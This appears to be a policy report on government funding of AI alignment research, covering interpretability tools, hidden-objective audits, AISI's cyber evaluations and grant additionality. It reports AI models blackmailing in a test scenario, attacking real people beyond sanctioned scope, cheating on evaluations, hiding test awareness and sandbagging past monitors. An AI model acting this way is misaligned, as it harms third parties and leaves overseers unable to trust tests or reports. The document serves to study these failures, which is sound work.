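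Researchers claim that each feature corresponds to a concept the model uses. They name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, or they have another model name it. They can then amplify or remove the feature and check whether the model's behaviour changes as they would expect from the name.

The penalty on feature use can also leave "holes" in a feature, a problem AISI wants researchers to work on. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for lies and another for lies about money. For a lie about money, activating only the narrower feature incurs a smaller penalty than activating both, so training may switch the general feature off in those cases. A monitor based on the general feature would then miss the lie.

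If features do match a model's concepts, probes built on them should work well, especially when training data are scarce or faulty. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They imagined a practitioner who tries several standard methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data, then measured whether adding autoencoder probes to the choices improved the practitioner's results on new data.

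With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Autoencoder probes also brought no meaningful gain when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. They often did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the new data differed from the training data, such as when it was in another language.

The feature names did help explain some failures. A probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a feature for objects used in scientific experiments, and dropping the irrelevant features improved it a little. But the researchers found that simpler methods could provide many of the same insights. Their tests used concepts with labelled examples, which suits ordinary probes, so the results are weaker evidence about searching for concepts that nobody has labelled.

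Researchers use circuit tracing to try to explain how features combine to produce a particular output. They draw an attribution graph, in which each connection shows an estimate of how much one feature contributed to another. They often calculate this estimate by multiplying the earlier feature's strength by a gradient, the rate at which the later feature would change if the earlier one changed slightly. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a graph might lead from web-spinning to spiders to the number eight.

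Such a graph describes one prompt, and its gradients are accurate only for small changes, so the real test is to make a large one. If the model does reach "eight" through a spider feature, replacing that feature with one for ants should produce "six".

### Reading words a model has not said

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran this test at Anthropic with a different tool. Their "Jacobian lens" lists the words that a model is ready to say, whether or not it goes on to say them. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the last layer, both at that token and at later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 varied prompts. This gives a matrix J, which they use to read any activations h from that layer:

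word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here W is the model's own step for converting last-layer activations to tokens, and norm is a rescaling step. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the sentence about webs, the lens showed "spider" in its middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction and changed nothing else, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, swaps like this produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

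The researchers also found that most of what their probes picked up had little direct effect on the model's answer. They built probes for the unspoken step without using the lens, then split each probe into a part that the lens could read and a remainder. The readable part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the readable part in later layers.

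Some computations don't use these words. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model worked on a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo as a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour might also become so automatic that the lens doesn't detect it. The lens only covers concepts that fit in a single token, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its readings.

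One of their experiments does show something that an ordinary safety test would miss. In a fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the emails. After the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the model said the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180.

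The model's good behaviour therefore depended partly on recognising the test. The 7% blackmail rate can't be taken as the rate in real use, because the scenario is contrived and the edit may have affected more than the model's awareness of being tested. In most of the edited runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds.

### Can auditors find a hidden objective?

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a game in which four teams tried to discover what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. The researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models favour chocolate. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, using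 methods that included sparse autoencoders, while the team that could only query the model did not. This is some of the best evidence for white-box access, but the training data may have helped the successful teams more than the activations did.

Gurnee and colleagues later applied their lens to this model. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 entries at the start of its answers, even when the question was unrelated, such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. The researchers already knew which words to look for, but an auditor who didn't would have had to pick them out from more ordinary entries such as "chat" and "assistant".

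A test is fairer when the auditors don't know in advance what they are looking for. *AI Interpretability* describes a competition that the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences has designed on this principle, in which teams must use interpretability tools to reveal deceptive behaviours.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) automated the game and ran it on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and had been further trained not to confess it. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

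With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many different openings, which the target model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format, and it did not use the target's internals. Sparse autoencoders helped little, and steering the target towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

White-box tools helped on the easier targets, which were models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had been through the weaker form of training against confession. The average success rate on these models rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour.

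Part of the problem was that the agent sometimes neglected a tool, couldn't separate evidence from noise, or had good evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis. A stronger agent or a human expert might get more out of the same tools. Still, a funder should ask for proof that an interpretability tool improves an audit, because finding relevant information in the activations is evidently not enough.

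### What AISI and AI Forge ask for

Lie detection is first on AISI's list. The institute asks whether there are "universal lying mechanisms" that an advanced AI system would have to use whenever it deceived anyone. If so, a detector aimed at them would be very hard to evade.

The evidence for a universal mechanism of deception is mixed so far. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes that distinguished deceptive from honest arguments with more than 90% accuracy in their best cases. They then repeatedly removed the direction they had found and searched for another, finding 20 directions that encoded deception in one small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. A detector that monitors only one direction may therefore be easy to evade. But a single mechanism could produce many directions, so these results don't rule out a universal one.

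AISI also asks how well detectors would work if developers trained models against them. As with reward hacks, fewer alarms could then mean either that models lie less or that they hide their lies better. Such training could happen by accident if a detector's outputs affect the training signal. Cooney and colleagues did not train any of their models against the detectors, and they call doing so an important next step. More recently, AISI has asked whether training for secrecy might make deception easier to detect from a model's internals, even as it becomes harder to detect in conversation.

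AISI also asks how to get the benefits of sparse autoencoders at a fraction of the cost, and whether the autoencoders would work on future models that reason through long chains of activations without writing anything down. Researchers currently name features by highlighting the tokens that activate them, which would help little if most of the reasoning happened between tokens.

The American questions come from DARPA's AI Forge. Its first interpretability challenge is to show which internal mechanisms cause a decision and to predict how they will behave under stress. Another is to produce automated explanations that a system continuously verifies, because a fluent explanation may have little to do with what the model computed. A third concerns agents, which set goals, make plans, use tools and update their memories. Operators should be able to trace why an agent took a whole sequence of actions.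 Researchers could test such an account by rerunning the agent with a single memory or tool result changed.

| Shared problem | AISI's version | AI Forge's version |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation is not enough | Separate an intent to deceive from the model's idea of what is true | Make testable claims about the causes of a decision |
| Experts can't examine everything by hand | Build AI agents that diagnose odd behaviour | Produce explanations automatically, with constant checks |
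| Models may come to exceed human knowledge | Try the methods on superhuman chess and biological models | Extract new concepts from models trained on scientific data |

A good method for testing causal claims would therefore serve both programmes. The programmes differ more in whom the work is for. AISI addresses its questions to specialists and is mainly concerned with models that deceive their developers or evaluators. DARPA's interpretability challenges focus on the operator, who may have to make a life-or-death decision with a system that acts faster than people can supervise it. They mention deception only once, as a danger of automated explanations.

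In this military setting, explanations also have to suit people in different roles, cover images, sound and other sensor data as well as text, and support accountability after a failure. In one challenge, researchers have to find the cause of a failure that emerged over a long series of interactions, without access to the model's internals. Mechanistic interpretability requires that access, so some of the money under DARPA's "interpretability" heading will go to other research.

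### Will it be ready in time?

One reason to doubt this is timing. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, cites a 2025 projection that reliably understanding models' internals could take five to ten years, and compares it with forecasts of human-level AI as early as 2027. Both are guesses, but if they are roughly right, governments will have to decide whether to rely on very powerful systems before anyone can explain how they work.

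Experiments give further reason for doubt. Sparse autoencoders attracted a great deal of research before Kantamneni and colleagues found that they added no consistent benefit to ordinary probes, and the best tool in *AuditBench* did not need access to a model's internals. A method that works on today's models may also fail on later models that use unfamiliar concepts or reason without words.

The Federation of American Scientists memo argues that the gap justifies more spending, and recommends grants, prizes, tax credits and a preference for interpretable systems in federal procurement. More spending is a solution only if lack of money is what holds the field back. Grants can pay for researchers and computing, but they can't by themselves provide the weights of a leading model or a method that beats simple baselines. The memo acknowledges scepticism about interpretability and says that a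 safety strategy also needs evaluations and control measures.

Interpretability can be useful long before it is complete. Once researchers have computed the Jacobian lens's matrix for a layer, applying it takes only one extra matrix multiplication, so a lab could use the lens to pick out transcripts for people to read. Some signals may also become clearer as models improve, as Cooney and colleagues found for prompted lies. The doubts about timing are a strong argument against any plan to certify a model as honest by 2027, but a much weaker one against funding tools that help auditors decide where to look.

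The alternatives also have weaknesses. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, as Sonnet 4.5 did in some of the blackmail runs. The most accurate detector of trained lies in AISI's study depends on models continuing to write out their reasoning in words. If they stop, their activations will be the main remaining evidence of how they reached an answer.

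## What do public institutes test in trained models, and how far can the results be trusted?

Researchers can't yet reliably read a model's intentions from its activations, so public institutes mostly study trained models by giving them tasks and recording what they do.

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers help it do its best. A propensity test measures what it tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave. A safeguard test measures how much effort a user needs to get past the developer's protections, such as refusal training and filters that block dangerous requests. The same model can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, it may be able to break into a company's network but rarely try unless told to, and its safeguards may or may not stop it from complying when a criminal tells it to.

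AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI has often switched off developers' filters when testing models' cybersecurity capabilities. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the public could get the same help from the released product. Safeguard tests check for that. In one such test, according to the news report *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, experts took six hours to find a method that defeated GPT-5.5's protections on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then patched the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the patch.

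### One evaluation from start to finish

AISI's April 2026 test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how a capability evaluation works. Such an evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and what they would need from an AI system. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes how the institute works with security agencies to identify dangerous scenarios, then lists the skills a model would need to make each one possible. In the Mythos Preview test, the attacker already has a foothold in a company's network and relies on the model to carry out the rest of the attack.

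AISI has 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In a typical task, the model must exploit a weakness to find a hidden string of characters, called a flag. Real attacks combine many such skills, so AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them.

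Testers then try to elicit the model's best performance. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, they told the model to attack, gave it access to the network and allowed it up to 100 million tokens per attempt. They scored each attempt on whether the model took over the whole network and on how many steps it completed. The step count separates a model that nearly succeeds from one that fails at the start. Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

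In its published report, AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The simulation had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

AISI spent five months building a harder network, called Zero Energy, with many of the defences the first one lacked. In December 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports, partly because the models' new behaviour suggested abilities the test had not measured. This is a reasonable claim about the models' skill, but a misconfigured router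 also let them reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network still had no human defence team, so the result is weak evidence of how an attack on a well-staffed company would go.

### How to read a small number of runs

A newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. That is twice the original success rate, but ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. One common version, the Wilson interval, includes every rate p for which

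|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of runs. For 3 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. At the upper end, the right-hand side is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 0.30, which is the gap between 60% and the observed 30%.

| Result | Count | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview finishes the network | 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |
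| Newer version finishes it | 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.4 tries to cheat on cyber tasks | 67 of 475 | 14% | 11–18% |
| Unsanctioned actions in July 2026, all models | 10 of 122 | 8% | 4.5–14% |

The first two intervals overlap a good deal, but that doesn't prove the versions are equally good, so a direct comparison is better. If they were equally good and 9 of the 20 attempts succeeded, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. There is other evidence that the newer version is better, though. It solved a second simulated network, which the earlier version had never finished, in 3 of 10 attempts.

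Small differences between published scores deserve the same caution. On expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap that The Decoder notes is within the margin of error. In April, AISI had reported 73% for Mythos Preview, and using that figure would reverse the ranking.

The last row of the table needs more care because the formula assumes that every run carries the same risk and that no run affects another, and neither was true here. In July 2026, AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. This implies that they occurred in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%), 1 of the 35 Sol runs (3%) and none of the 44 runs with the other models, so the overall rate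 of 8% is a poor estimate for any one model. Later agents also found and reused what earlier ones had left online, so the runs were not independent and the interval is too narrow.

The test setup also affected the result. Some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. OpenAI reports that the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. But AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people and had deliberately given them internet access. The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

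AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. It then tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, and by 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### When the model knows it is in a test

More runs would narrow these intervals, but they can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. A test might do so because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In the blackmail experiment with Sonnet 4.5, good behaviour depended partly on that recognition. A model may also recognise a test without saying so, and people who read only its written reasoning would miss this. The website Failure First, summarising Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, gives a figure of about 29% for such unstated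 awareness.

It is difficult to hide a test from the agent being tested. AISI placed an open-source agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and tried to conceal who was running it. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred a human operator's identity and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research.

The July incident raises the possibility that a model will behave worse because it believes nothing is real, whereas people usually worry that it will behave better when it suspects a test. In a follow-up experiment, AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far and repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the model went on attacking at the same rate. It sometimes agreed that an attack would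 be harmful and then carried on, and it mistook real targets for simulated ones but never the reverse. AISI called this motivated reasoning. If that is right, making a test more realistic won't necessarily change what the model does, and the model's stated belief about the test is not a reliable guide to why it acted.

Changing one fact at a time, as AISI did here, is a promising remedy because it tests whether a belief affects behaviour. It works better than asking the model, but it requires many runs for each scenario.

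### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a capability test could also fail it on purpose. AISI's research agenda lists three forms of this "sandbagging". A model might underperform when it detects a test, behave well until evidence suggests that testing is over, or misbehave so rarely that a limited test is unlikely to catch it. If a model misbehaves in one run in 1,000, a test of 122 runs has about an 11% chance of catching it, while a million uses would include about 1,000 cases.

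OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could deliberately underperform without detection when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. The researchers were mostly testing what the model could do under instruction, so the finding doesn't show that Astra underperforms deliberately without being told to. But it weakens any safety claim that relies on reading the model's reasoning.

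AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging in a game where some researchers hide it and others look for it. Training a model on the task should also bring out ability it was holding back. But the training may teach it something new, so a better score afterwards doesn't prove that it was hiding anything. AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* asks researchers for ways to elicit a model's best effort without teaching it the skill.

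### Leaked answers, cheating and the scoring rule

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers were in the model's training data. A high score may then reflect memory rather than skill. To reduce this risk, AISI keeps some tasks private in AgentHarm, its test of whether agents refuse harmful requests.

Developers can cause a similar problem in propensity tests by training a model on scenarios like those in the test. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives models difficult or impossible tasks. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the permitted targets in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Weeks later, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in AISI's simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both results may be correct, since the tests used different scenarios, but Astra's zero rate did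 not carry over to AISI's setting. On 9 September, before AISI's report, OpenAI amended its system card to say which alignment evaluations it built after training and to warn that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

Models can also look for the answers while the test is running. If the scoring rule checks only whether the flag is correct, a model that finds the solution online gets full marks. This is the same problem as reward hacking, except that it distorts a measurement instead of a training signal. AISI had a language model read the full record of each run and identify actions that broke the rules. Every model AISI tested sometimes tried to cheat, from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. These rates are lower bounds because the model reading the records may have missed some attempts.

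Asking the models about their cheating didn't help much. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that they described it as wrong less than half the time and often didn't mention it in their reasoning. AISI therefore has people review transcripts before it publishes a capability score. It knows of no successful cheating in its published results, but it can't count cases its reviewers missed. The review also takes time, which is scarce when a developer wants to release a model.

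### Weak elicitation and tests that run out

A model may do badly only because the testers gave it poor tools or too little computing power. AISI estimates how the length of cyber tasks that models can complete has changed over time, and for this it allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the budget on its simulated networks. The low limit leads AISI to underestimate what models can do, but it keeps the comparison between old and new models fair.

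With that token limit, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of tasks that models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and the test was becoming too easy to measure their abilities well. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, and without the token limit, success rates were too high to calculate a task length. The tasks' difficulty is also uncertain, because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

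The obvious remedy is to run harder tests for longer, but each run costs money. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra's median solution to Zero Energy cost $429 and took nearly 43 hours. AISI has released a tool that continues an evaluation where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. AISI also uses hierarchical statistical models, which estimate a model's ability on one task partly from its results on related tasks and similar models' results. This extracts more information from sparse data, but only if the tasks are actually related.

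### What AISI asks benchmark designers for

The testers know the right answers to most of these tests. Alignment researchers also need benchmarks for work that people can't easily check, such as advice on a research project. AISI asks applicants to its alignment fund to design such benchmarks.

One of AISI's research questions concerns debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges. A dishonest system might make an argument so long and complicated that the honest one can't find the faulty step, even though it knows the argument is wrong. AISI wants a set of questions on which this tactic works, so that researchers can measure whether a new form of debate prevents it. It also wants benchmarks for judges that see only part of an agent's work.

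Models improve at most benchmarks simply by becoming more capable, so a rising score doesn't show progress on alignment. AISI therefore also asks for realistic problems on which larger models do no better, or even do worse, and for a benchmark of research advice whose scores don't rise with general capability. An improvement on such a test would be much stronger evidence that a new training method works. The research advice benchmark may be difficult to build, since giving good advice requires considerable general ability.

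### Why governments started with testing

AISI opened in November 2023 and by February 2024 was testing models before their release, but it didn't name the first winners of its alignment fund until February 2026. Its agenda puts informing policymakers first among its routes to impact, and ministers can immediately use a finding about what a model can do. The state also has expertise in cyber attacks and weapons that a university or a lab may lack. Testing a frontier model doesn't require the means to train one, but it does require access. AISI has no legal power to demand that access (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). An outside tester is also useful where a company would otherwise be the only judge of its own product.

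But finding a fault in a model doesn't fix it. Researchers had reported cheating in frontier models more than a year before AISI found it in every model it tested. AISI says that training models not to cheat would be a more fundamental fix than catching them. Tests before release can also miss faults. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour emerged only in internal use after a 24-hour alignment review. It argues that control should depend more on gradual release and monitoring.

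Developers can't tell whether a training method worked without an evaluation. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that training techniques matter a great deal. A developer could change one of those techniques and measure whether cheating falls, though the result may be mixed. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that when OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, but Astra was flagged more often for searching for login credentials. A developer that looked only at the total would have missed that increase.

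Some testing budgets do more for alignment research than others. A test helps if developers can use the results to choose between training methods and the testers keep enough of the tasks private that nobody can train a model to pass them. A one-off capability score, such as the Zero Energy result, can show companies that they need to improve their defences, but it gives developers little guidance on making the model behave as intended.

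## Why should governments pay for research that the labs also do?

Frontier labs test their own models, employ interpretability researchers and do most of the work on post-training. A government that funds the same subjects may pay for research that would have happened anyway. To justify the spending, it has to find work that the labs neglect, or work that is more valuable when someone outside the labs does it.

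### What companies leave undone

Economists call something a public good if many people can use it at once and it is hard to exclude those who haven't paid. A published safety method nearly fits this definition. Suppose a method costs £1m to develop and would be worth £400,000 to each of five labs. The labs would gain £2m in total, but a lab that paid for it alone would lose £600,000 while its rivals gained £1.6m. The public would benefit too, including people who never buy anything from a lab.

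Labs publish some of their safety work. Anthropic, for example, released the constitutional method and the Jacobian lens, both of which any rival can copy. The argument for public funding therefore implies that labs will do some safety research, but too little. It is weakest for methods that improve a lab's own product. Labs may also keep their most valuable methods secret, so a public grant can pay for publication as well as research.

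In the policy memo *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025) expects companies to fix failures that cost them money, such as chatbots that give bad customer service. The memo predicts that they will neglect basic research on how capabilities emerge, and dangers that arise when many agents interact, because it is unclear who would be liable. It infers this from companies' incentives and gives no figures for what they spend. The memo also proposes a consortium in which government-funded researchers would work on companies' "deployment challenges" while the companies kept full commercial rights, but companies already have good reason to pay for that work themselves.

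DARPA justifies its AI Forge programme by saying the research lacks an early commercial payoff. This argument fits some of the programme's challenges better than others. Few ordinary customers need an agent that can handle several levels of classified information without leaking any between them. Many would pay for a secure sandbox or a way to correct an agent mid-task, and labs need both for their own agents. When the US plan came out, Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, called for the programme to add subjects that industry neglects, such as interactions between agents.

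*Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI's announcement of its gift to the Alignment Project, gives a different reason for supporting outside research. It says the field needs independent teams to test diverse assumptions, including ideas that would still matter if today's dominant methods stop working. The project funds subjects such as complexity theory, game theory and cryptography, in which a university is at little disadvantage without its own frontier model. OpenAI's argument is good because labs that use similar methods can all make the same mistake. But it only supports grants to people who think differently from the labs, and a review panel that prefers familiar methods would fund work similar to what the labs already do.

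The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, from July 2025, says that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, a lack of trust. Kraprayoon makes a similar case and cites a poll in which only 32% of Americans said they trust AI. Neither document shows that alignment research would increase trust, and some people may distrust AI because they worry about their jobs or privacy. If trust does increase adoption, AI companies already have a commercial motive to earn it. Trust is a better argument for funding independent testing, because customers have reason to doubt a company's assessment of its own product.

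### How much new work does a grant buy?

Additionality is the share of funded work that nobody would have done without the funding. If p is the share that someone would probably have done anyway, then:

new work = grant × (1 − p)

Suppose a lab would have done 80% of a feedback-training project anyway. A £1m grant for it buys only £200,000 of new work. If a theory project has a 20% chance of going ahead privately, the same grant buys £800,000 of new work on average. The feedback project would have to be four times as useful per pound of work to be an equally good use of the grant.

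The table applies the formula to the main kinds of alignment funding. The values of p are guesses for illustration, not estimates from data.

| Funded work | Guess at p | New work per £1m |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI feedback cheaper or better on ordinary tasks | 80–90% | £100,000–£200,000 |
| Finding out when AI judges fail on work people can't check | 30–60% | £400,000–£700,000 |
| Building new interpretability tools | 40–80% | £200,000–£600,000 |
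| Checking published interpretability claims | 10–30% | £700,000–£900,000 |
| Repeating capability tests that labs already run | 70–90% | £100,000–£300,000 |
| Independent tests of unreleased models | 0–20% | £800,000–£1m |

Labs save money when AI feedback improves, so they would probably fund most of that work themselves. They have less to gain from a study showing that their AI judges are unreliable, though they do fund some research on oversight. A team mostly at Anthropic developed the consistency training that AISI asks applicants to extend.

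The chance that an evaluation would happen without public funding depends on who runs it, because a lab can't independently check itself. Private organisations such as METR also test models, so some independent tests might happen without public funding.

The guess is weakest for new interpretability tools. Labs have built some of the best ones, and philanthropists also fund the field, but a lab could drop a line of research as soon as it looked unpromising. The range in the table is wide enough that a grant for such a tool could be either poor or fairly good value.

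The formula also leaves out publication. Suppose a lab would do 80% of a project but publish only half of what it did. Without a grant, the public would see 40% of the results, so a £1m grant would add £600,000 of public knowledge, not the £200,000 the formula gives. High additionality also doesn't prove that a project is valuable, since companies may have ignored it because it was a bad idea.

Public money can also attract private money. DARPA hopes that early research will reduce the technical risk of its challenges enough for frontier companies to invest in them. If that happens, the grant's effect would be larger than the work it paid for.

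A funder could replace some of these guesses with evidence. AISI turned down 41 shortlisted proposals in its first alignment round, and it could check how many went ahead with other money. If most did, the grants probably added little. The rejected proposals may have been worse, so the fairest comparison is between projects just above and just below the cut-off.

### Could alignment research speed up capabilities?

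Methods that make a model follow instructions also make it easier to sell, and the revenue can pay for a more powerful model. Public funding for alignment could therefore speed up the development of the systems it is meant to make safe. It could also pay for capability research labelled as safety research.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues studied this kind of mislabelling. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and put every benchmark on the same scale. They then found the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models, known as the first principal component. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings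 matched. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are in the same order, and −100% means they are in reverse order.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in scalable oversight research) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
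| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to bypass its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability, so a lab could raise its scores just by training a bigger model. The negative correlations point to problems that get worse as models improve. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives a similar example, in which GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 can't.

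These correlations don't show that work on a benchmark speeds up AI development. They come from comparing different models, while researchers who test a safety method often keep the model fixed and change only the method. Ren and colleagues accept that this can isolate a safety improvement, but they argue that researchers tend to stop doing it once a benchmark becomes popular. MT-Bench is also a narrow test of alignment. It measures whether people would like a model's answers, which reveals little about what the model would do in a situation its developers did not foresee.

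More recent work shows how much such correlations depend on the choice of metric and models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of agents' actions and decides which are unsafe. Across 20 models, the average of a model's accuracy on safe and on unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge, while accuracy on safe records alone had a correlation of 0.16. The second correlation had been 0.85 for their first nine models, so if they had stopped there, they would have called accuracy on safe records a test of capability.

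R-Judge's official score has another flaw. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores:

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69 without reading anything. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower. The study is exploratory and the researchers ran each model only once, but the flaw in the metric follows from its formula.

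Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work when they apply for grants, and they recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. A public funder could easily require this, provided that applicants test enough models. A funder worried about capabilities can also use additionality as a guide. Labs are most likely to pay for methods that make models much more useful, so leaving those methods to the labs avoids both advancing capabilities and funding work that would happen anyway. A strict ban on funding such methods would go too far, though, because a good way of supervising advanced AI could easily make it more useful as well.

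### Can grants keep up with the models?

The UK launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025. It made its first awards, to projects in eight countries, in February 2026, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. Nearly seven months is quick for a research grant, but a lab can release several models in that time. DARPA plans to update its list of challenges every six months. Kraprayoon suggests small, fast grants through existing NSF schemes, run by researchers on fixed terms, and estimates the cost at about $40m a year.

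Academics also tend to study weaker models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models tested in 12,668 papers with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The lag was growing by about four points a year. Most papers did not say when the tests took place, so the researchers had to estimate many of the dates. For the 746 papers that gave dates, the median lag was only 3.52 points.

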